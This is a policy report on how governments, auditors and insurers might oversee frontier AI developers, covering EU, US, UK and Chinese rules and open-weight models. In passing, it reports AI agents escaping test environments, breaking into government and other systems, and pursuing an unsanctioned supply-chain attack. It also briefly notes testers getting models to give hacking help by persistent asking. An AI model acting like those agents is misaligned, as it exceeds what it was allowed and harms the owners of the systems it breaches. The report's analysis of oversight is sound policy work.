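The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license "independent verification organizations" to check developers against safety criteria. The idea came from the non-profit Fathom, whose chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that evaluators without government oversight will start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. A licensed evaluator could lose its licence as well as its clients. California has already enacted two related laws, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

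Licensing works only if someone checks the licence holders. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, though her company sells accredited AI assurance services and would probably gain from an accreditation rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a body like the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

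If only a few AI auditors were licensed, they could collect fees for years without being much good, as credit rating agencies could. From 1975, American financial rules relied on ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised, and for decades it recognised very few. Banks and investors needed those agencies' ratings to satisfy the rules, whether or not they believed them.

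Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. It will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Developers covered by such a law can no longer avoid an audit because the results might be embarrassing. But audits were already compulsory in Gujarat when auditors were passing most of the factories that broke the limit. The effect of the Illinois requirement will depend on who selects and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone repeats their work.

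Annual audits are also infrequent compared with how often this industry releases models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, an annual auditor could review how the company decides to release models, but most of those decisions would already have been made.

### Insurers as checkers

An insurer that must pay for a disaster has its own reason to prevent one. It can inspect a developer, charge more for bad practices or refuse cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that such oversight could be especially useful against catastrophes, where customers put little pressure on developers and a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

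Insurance can also make a company more careless, since someone else will pay for part of the damage. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers. The law would require developers to buy cover for catastrophes and forbid each from setting up its own insurer. With only one insurer, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. But a mutual would be answerable to the companies it inspects, so the largest could press it to be lenient with them.

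The small number of developers makes the premium very hard to calculate. A car insurer learns from millions of drivers, whereas an insurer of six developers gains six company-years of experience a year. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the risks were independent, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be

0.99^60 ≈ 55%

If six developers each had a 1% yearly risk of causing an insured loss, and those risks were independent, the chance of ten years without a loss would be about 55%. With a yearly risk of 2%, it would be about 30%. Ten years without a loss would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk was 1% rather than 2%, even though the fair yearly premium for $10 billion of cover would be $100 million at the lower risk and $200 million at the higher one. An insurer could rule out only yearly risks above about 5% with reasonable confidence.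 The risks are probably not independent, because several developers could overlook the same weakness.

The insurer would have to learn mostly from near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but does no harm. Developers know about many near misses that nobody else sees. The insurer would therefore need the same access to logs, tests and staff as any other auditor, and a law that made insurance compulsory would give the insurer strong leverage to demand that access.

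## Can governments set standards for companies whose expertise they need?

Only a government can legally require a frontier developer to open its records, pay a fine or withdraw a model. But officials often have to learn from developers what a sensible requirement would be, and then get access to the developers' models to test it. The European Union has the broadest legal powers over these companies, Britain has the best-funded testing institute, and the United States has shown that it can force a leading model off the market, but no government has all three.

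### What governments get from developers

A government usually cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no regulator in the country can test an AI system before release or stop the release.

Developers are also the first to know about many accidents. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government called the disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman.

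Governments also recruit from the same small pool of experts as private auditors do. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty" because the government cannot match private pay. People also move from government to AI companies. Liam Booth-Smith, who runs Anthropic's European business, was chief of staff to the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Hiring experts from industry gives governments knowledge they could not get otherwise, but officials may go easy on companies that could later employ them.

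Governments use the same models in their own work. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, British MPs saw the ban as a warning about relying on allies for critical technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*.

### The American and British testing institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) changed its name in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The table compares it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), using figures from AISI, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (an Associated Press story, 2026), and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

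| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | £66 million, or about $88 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to unreleased models | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 | Henry de Zoete |

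In six months, METR, the non-profit evaluator, raised commitments worth seven times the American centre's yearly budget. The centre's shortage of money affects what it can find. An AI agent with more computing power has more chances to break into a system, so a cheap test can make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI warned of this in July and added that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (quoted in MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Tests also need secure facilities. AISI had its own incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one made through software the target relies on).

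The American centre does get valuable access. It has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, which matters because evaluators can't measure how much a model could reveal about pathogens if it refuses every question about them. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use secret knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator has.

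The centre's weakness is that nobody has to act on its results. Transformer reports that the centre played only a minor role in the administration's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's models and to delay, then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Senior officials and business leaders competed for influence over those decisions.

In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

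Even a Republican senator, Ted Budd, asked the administration to let the centre publish again. In his letter, he presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The centre did publish draft guidance for comment in November. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is about measuring how much a model helps people do things they otherwise could not.

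Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress findings, while others think the change could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House had already removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, in April after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

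The centre's official duties can also conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models for national-security risks but must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation.

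AISI has no more legal power than its American counterpart, but it seems to have more influence. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several flaws that AISI had found and none that the American centre had found. In another test, AISI's staff took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI shares such findings with the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Developers cooperate partly because they get skilled testing for free.

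### When Washington controls British access

British testing also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

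Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that De Zoete told MPs no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. If American officials must finish their review first, AISI may also have to wait for its smaller American counterpart.

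### The EU's law and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires any developer that sells a model with "systemic risk" in Europe to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, require safety measures, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

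The Commission calculates the maximum fine from the previous year's revenue, which helps a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, so the maximum in 2026 would be about $138 million, or 15 hours of revenue at its October rate. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is therefore a more serious threat than a fine for now, though the maximum will exceed $1 billion in 2027.

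The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, and about 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Developers also met the experts in separate workshops, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. Without hearing from developers, though, the experts might have required tests that nobody could run.

Under the finished code, published in July 2025, developers must examine four dangers in particular: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Each developer still sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, but it must justify them to the Commission and normally bring in outside evaluators. A developer must make a first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity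 breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions. Refusal is therefore less damaging than under the White House Accord, where a company that does not sign has no duties.

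Formal European standards are meant to replace the code eventually. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. But the first AI standards mostly concern uses such as software for screening job applicants, and they are running late. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half the members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. Governments choose such bodies for their expertise, and many of the experts work in industry.

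International standards have a similar limitation. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and not its models. OpenAI's information-security certificate is similar. Formal standards also often take around three years to write, and by then the models they were written for are obsolete.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after their agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. The investigations would test the Commission's new powers, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers would not apply to some of the most worrying incidents so far.

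### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers write most of the standard they must meet. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company commits to a test in its framework and then skips it, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company may weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

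Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which few other laws cover. The state has no general right to test the models itself.

The Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, assessed SB 53 in November in *Trust but Verify* (2026). The paper presents the law as an answer to a dilemma, since acting too early can lock in bad rules and waiting for evidence can leave people exposed. The law is supposed to produce that evidence by making companies disclose what they do, so that later laws can be stricter where necessary.

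Carnegie calls the law a "critical first step" but finds that California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and plan for AI that fully automates AI research. These are large gaps, because a state that cannot evaluate a model has to trust much of what the company discloses. The report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. One now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, another for Anthropic and a third for OpenAI.

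New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits. Congress could override these laws. An early draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, would have limited state regulation, which cost it the support of most Democrats.

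### Plans for stronger powers

The House of Commons business committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in October. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported binding rules. Google DeepMind said its priority was standards, and Meta praised Britain's existing regulators. De Zoete told the committee that AISI does not certify models or approve or reject their release.

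OpenAI and Anthropic said they would act if British officials warned them about a dangerous model. OpenAI's representative added that the company does not always control a model that someone else provides to customers, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. A developer's promise may therefore not be enough when a cloud provider runs the model.

The committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Nobody has a legal right to examine the models, verify developers' claims or halt dangerous training. Developers do not have to report near misses, and employees who raise concerns have too little protection. The committee also wants special safeguards for models that nobody can recall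 after release.

It proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' limit. Similarly, in US aviation, accident investigators cannot fine an airline. Engineers may speak more openly to an institute that does not punish their employer. But if the institute still depends on voluntary access, the regulator will have little evidence to act on, so the right of access matters more than the number of agencies.

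The government has not committed to such a law, though Narayan said in August that it might legislate if voluntary arrangements stopped working, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed an international "Manchester Compact" for 2027, and AISI is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

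Australia announced a plan on 10 November that would give a new regulator binding powers. Frontier developers operating there would have to:

- maintain security throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

The plan promises "significant penalties" but does not yet define a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident. It also does not specify whether the government could use a company's own incident report against it. Protection from punishment would encourage companies to report early, but too much protection would let a careless developer avoid penalties by reporting its own incidents.

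The most modest bill in Washington would write the American testing centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and give it $20 million a year (House Science Committee, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The bill would make the centre harder for a president to close, but developers could still refuse to let it test their models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three more ambitious federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The third proposal is a revised version of the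 FRONTIER Act.

Amodei published his own legislative principles in November. They include risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He would also let the government block risky training and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That rule would cover a model's use inside the company before any sale, where the European law may be weakest. But an official would have to judge what counts as "much stronger", and would need the developer's unreleased test results to do so.

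Even an outright ban would need this kind of expertise. A British private member's bill would prohibit AI that can seriously damage national security by displacing or circumventing human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). To enforce the ban, someone would have to establish that a model had that ability before it did such damage.

### Can one government's rule become everyone's?

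The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". It happens when a market is too valuable to leave and making a separate product for it costs more than following its rules everywhere. Having few frontier developers strengthens the effect, because one rule can change the models that most of the world uses.

Suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of Π worldwide and a share s of it in one jurisdiction. A rule on how to train or secure a model costs F a year. The developer has only one model to train, so it must either comply for everyone or leave that market. It complies if

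F < s × Π

If a company earns $10 billion in profit worldwide, a jurisdiction that provides 20% of that profit can impose costs of up to $2 billion, while one that provides 2% can impose only $200 million. Ten of these smaller jurisdictions could achieve as much as the large one if they all adopted the same rule.

Rules about release are easier to confine to one country. If one country requires a 60-day wait, the developer can still launch everywhere else on the first day. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. OpenAI brought it back with an age check for Italian users and a form, not offered to Americans, that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

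Disclosure spreads more easily because anyone can read a published framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU. A developer may also find it simpler to run one incident team that meets New York's 72-hour deadline than to follow a different deadline for California.

A company can instead withhold the product. In 2024 Meta said that, because of regulatory uncertainty, it would not release in the EU its next multimodal Llama models, which could process images as well as text. Customers lose a useful product and may blame their government, but the company loses sales to its competitors. The threat is much stronger when all the leading developers withhold their products, though an agreement to do so would raise antitrust problems.

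A small country can refuse to let a developer sell a model there, but that gives it little protection from the developer's mistakes elsewhere. An agent running in an American data centre can reach an Australian health website even if the agent isn't sold in Australia.

The US government can complicate other governments' efforts to set standards. If the EU demands a model for testing and the US forbids the developer to share it, the company cannot obey both. It would probably stop offering the model in Europe, and European officials would have learned nothing about it.

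### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also set standards as a customer, by refusing to buy a model that lacks a safeguard. In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, however, the developer wanted limits on how the government used its model, and the government refused them.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, less than a day of the company's revenue at its late-2026 rate. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

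The government argued that the law and elected officials, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces operate. It also feared that a company able to change its model could interfere during an operation. Both concerns are serious, because Anthropic is unelected and commanders need to know that a system will keep working as it has before.

Anthropic replied that current models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that surveillance law was not written for AI that can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from scattered data. A supplier can normally decide what it sells, and the Pentagon could have stopped buying from Anthropic without punishing it, since other leading developers were willing to sell.

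Courts have reached different results under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

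The appeals court's reasoning could discourage some safety measures. A developer that can monitor its model, update its safeguards and cut off abuse is easier to hold to a safety standard, but that control can also make it look like an unreliable military supplier. Governments could avoid part of this conflict by specifying in contracts when a developer may intervene and who settles disagreements.

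### Which of the five powers governments hold

The table applies the five powers to the main public authorities as of early December 2026.

| Power | European Union | California | United Kingdom | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Broad duties in law, with details in a code | Disclosure duties, while developers write the safety rules | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance |
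| Test | Yes, by law | No general right | By agreement | By agreement |
| Certify | No | No | No | No |
| Enforce | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal | Fines | No specific power over frontier models | Export controls and purchasing decisions |
| Change | Yes, through the Commission and legislators | Yes, through legislators | Its own guidance only | Its own guidance only |

The EU comes closest to having all five, but its ability to use them depends on scarce experts and on what counts as research. California can enforce promises that it did not write. Britain can find a serious flaw but cannot stop the release.

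The US government, by contrast, can stop a release, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without first publishing the standard developers must meet. If Congress gave the testing centre legal access to models and required release decisions to follow published criteria, officials would have to justify blocking a release with the model's test results. Developers could then prepare for the test, and the public could see when officials had overruled the results for political reasons.

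## What happens to standards when some developers stay outside?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord build nearly all the most capable AI models, but other developers' models account for most of the usage on some platforms. Several of those developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these developers are only months behind the leaders. A standard that only the six companies follow can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but probably cannot prevent it. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to prepare.

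### How much the six signatories cover

CNA reports that on 3 December the White House met the six companies that had signed the Accord in September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Capable developers outside the Accord include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and Microsoft and Amazon in the United States. Of these, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

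The Accord's coverage looks best when measured by capability. By a rough count from Epoch AI's scores for May 2026, signatories built about 17 of the 20 most capable models, counting variants such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro separately. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu built the others.

Coverage is much lower when measured by use. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives figures for 5–11 October from OpenRouter, a marketplace for programmers. Chinese models received about 48% of requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. Even if xAI, Meta and Nvidia received all the rest, the signatories' share was at most about 52%.

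The signatories' share was probably lower seven weeks later. OpenRouter's models processed 252 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). The Chinese models among the nine most popular processed 166 trillion of them, which leaves at most 34% for the signatories. A single DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion. The October figures count requests and the November figures count tokens, so they are not strictly comparable, but Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models had already led for 30 weeks in a row.

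| Measure | Signatories' share |
|---|---|
| Best public model, December 2026 | All of it |
| 20 most capable models, May 2026 | About 85% |
| Requests on OpenRouter, early October | 40–52% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, late November | At most 34% |

OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, so Chinese developers have a larger share there than in the whole market. At DeepSeek's lowest price of 15 cents per million input tokens, 100 trillion tokens would cost $15 million, about a hundredth of what Anthropic earns in a week.

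The right measure depends on the danger. If only the newest models can break into a well-defended network, the six cover nearly every model that can do it. But less capable models can write convincing scam emails, and for that harm, share of use is the better measure.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone releases a stronger open-weight model. None had appeared by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

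Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score must be higher, the average lag is six months.

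Both methods may understate the gap. Developers sometimes keep their best models private. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

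For safety standards, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous abilities matters more than how far they lag overall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. For most of 2025, the lag had been 6–10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6–7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

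Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out between those two Zhipu models. The American and British testing institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Its safeguards did not stop the attempt, though NIST reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

### What a lag of six months buys

A closed developer's safeguards keep people from using a dangerous capability only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it too. AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

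Suppose a closed developer finishes a model on 1 January that can find serious flaws in hospital networks, and releases it at once with good safeguards. An open-weight model with the same ability appears 180 days later, on 30 June. If hospitals need 240 days to find and fix their flaws with the closed model's help, they are exposed for 60 days.

If a safety standard made the developer wait 60 days before release, the result would depend on how the open-weight developer catches up and whether the hospitals also have to wait.

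| Closed developer's policy | Days exposed if the outsider works at its own pace | Days exposed if the outsider must first distil the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 60 | 60 |
| Wait 60 days, and hospitals wait too | 120 | 60 |
| Wait 60 days, but hospitals get access on 1 January | 60 | 0 |

If everyone waits, an independent outsider uses the time to catch up while the hospitals do nothing. Giving defenders early access avoids this, which is a strong argument for programmes like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, despite the problems with how Anthropic chose the project's members.

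In practice, defenders may have less than 180 days. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Against such attacks, delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would help more than another month of safeguards on closed models.

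### How outsiders weaken a standard

If a closed model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can use an open one. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. A long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro did less well than Opus on those attacks, but extra attempts can make up for some of the difference.

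Ordinary users seem to choose Chinese models mainly for their price. Dong-A Ilbo reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, about 13 times DeepSeek's lowest price. If safety monitoring added a fifth to OpenAI's price, it would be about 16 times DeepSeek's, which would probably lead few customers to switch. A rule that made closed models refuse legitimate security work could lead more customers to switch.

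Developers also cannot apply later rules to weights they have already released. If the signatories agree on a stricter filter in 2027, they can add it to every closed model they still offer, but nobody can add it to the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

Outsiders can gain if the leaders slow down. Moonshot is 93 days behind, so a three-month pause by the six would let it catch up if it kept its current pace. The more it relies on distillation, the less it would gain, because a developer that learns from the leaders' models would soon run out of better ones to copy.

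### Reasons to worry less

Outsiders may never reach the frontier, because they have less compute. Küsters and Kullas (2026) found in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* that open models had become viable alternatives to closed ones but that compute was still the most serious bottleneck. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers who publish weights get less of this feedback because they do not see how most people use their models.

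Having less compute slows followers down but doesn't stop them. According to Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and xAI used 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, though Epoch calls the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher with about one-86th of the compute. Its training compute is also below the thresholds in the European and Californian laws. Rules based on training compute are therefore likely to miss efficient followers, even when their models can do what a regulated model could do six months earlier.

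Buyers could extend the standard to outside developers by demanding it. A bank that must answer to its own regulator may refuse a model that has not had an external audit, however cheap the model is. But the bank's purchasing rules would not stop criminals from using that model.

Open weights also have safety benefits. AISI's researchers use them to study what happens inside models, which they cannot do through a chat window. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since most hospitals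 have far fewer skilled engineers than Hugging Face.

Open models reduce customers' dependence on a few companies and on the government that regulates those companies. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models protect users against government interference with access to information. When an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, a business running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept access to that model. But open-weight development is also concentrated. *Technically* cites a finding that 70% of developers who built new models on existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 used Alibaba's Qwen.

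### Safety practices in China

Chinese developers have made promises similar to those of Western companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and be more open about risks. Like the White House Accord, and unlike the Seoul commitments, their commitments contain no thresholds for stopping development.

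The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed scheme, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. Neither organisation can make DeepSeek or Moonshot follow the framework.

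The Chinese government has more power over a public launch than the British or Californian authorities do. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. One official standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Many of those questions concern politics, so passing the test is weak evidence about whether a model can break into a network. The rules apply to services for the public in China, so a developer that only publishes weights for download may fall outside them.

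China's draft controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the final version treated publishing weights as an export, it could affect open-weight developers far more than the White House Accord does.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

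Moonshot went beyond a promise by changing what it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on. During development, it found that hacking material had got into the text used midway through training and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that the company removed this material from both stages and kept general programming.

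Moonshot also trained a similar version without these precautions. That version scored 90.5% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released model scored 81.0%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still did better than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express.

Filtering has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The filtering remained effective even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Hacking may be harder to filter out, because it relies heavily on the general programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep.

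The Indian Express reports that Moonshot does not want its open-weight models to be better at hacking than the best existing models. That rule lets it release a more dangerous model each time a closed developer releases one that is better at hacking. Meta's threshold for biological weapons has the same weakness. Moonshot's rule also does not account for the difference between a closed model with monitoring and an open one without it. Still, Moonshot accepted a worse score on a commercially useful skill, even though it had not signed the Accord and no American rule required the sacrifice.

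### Ways to widen coverage

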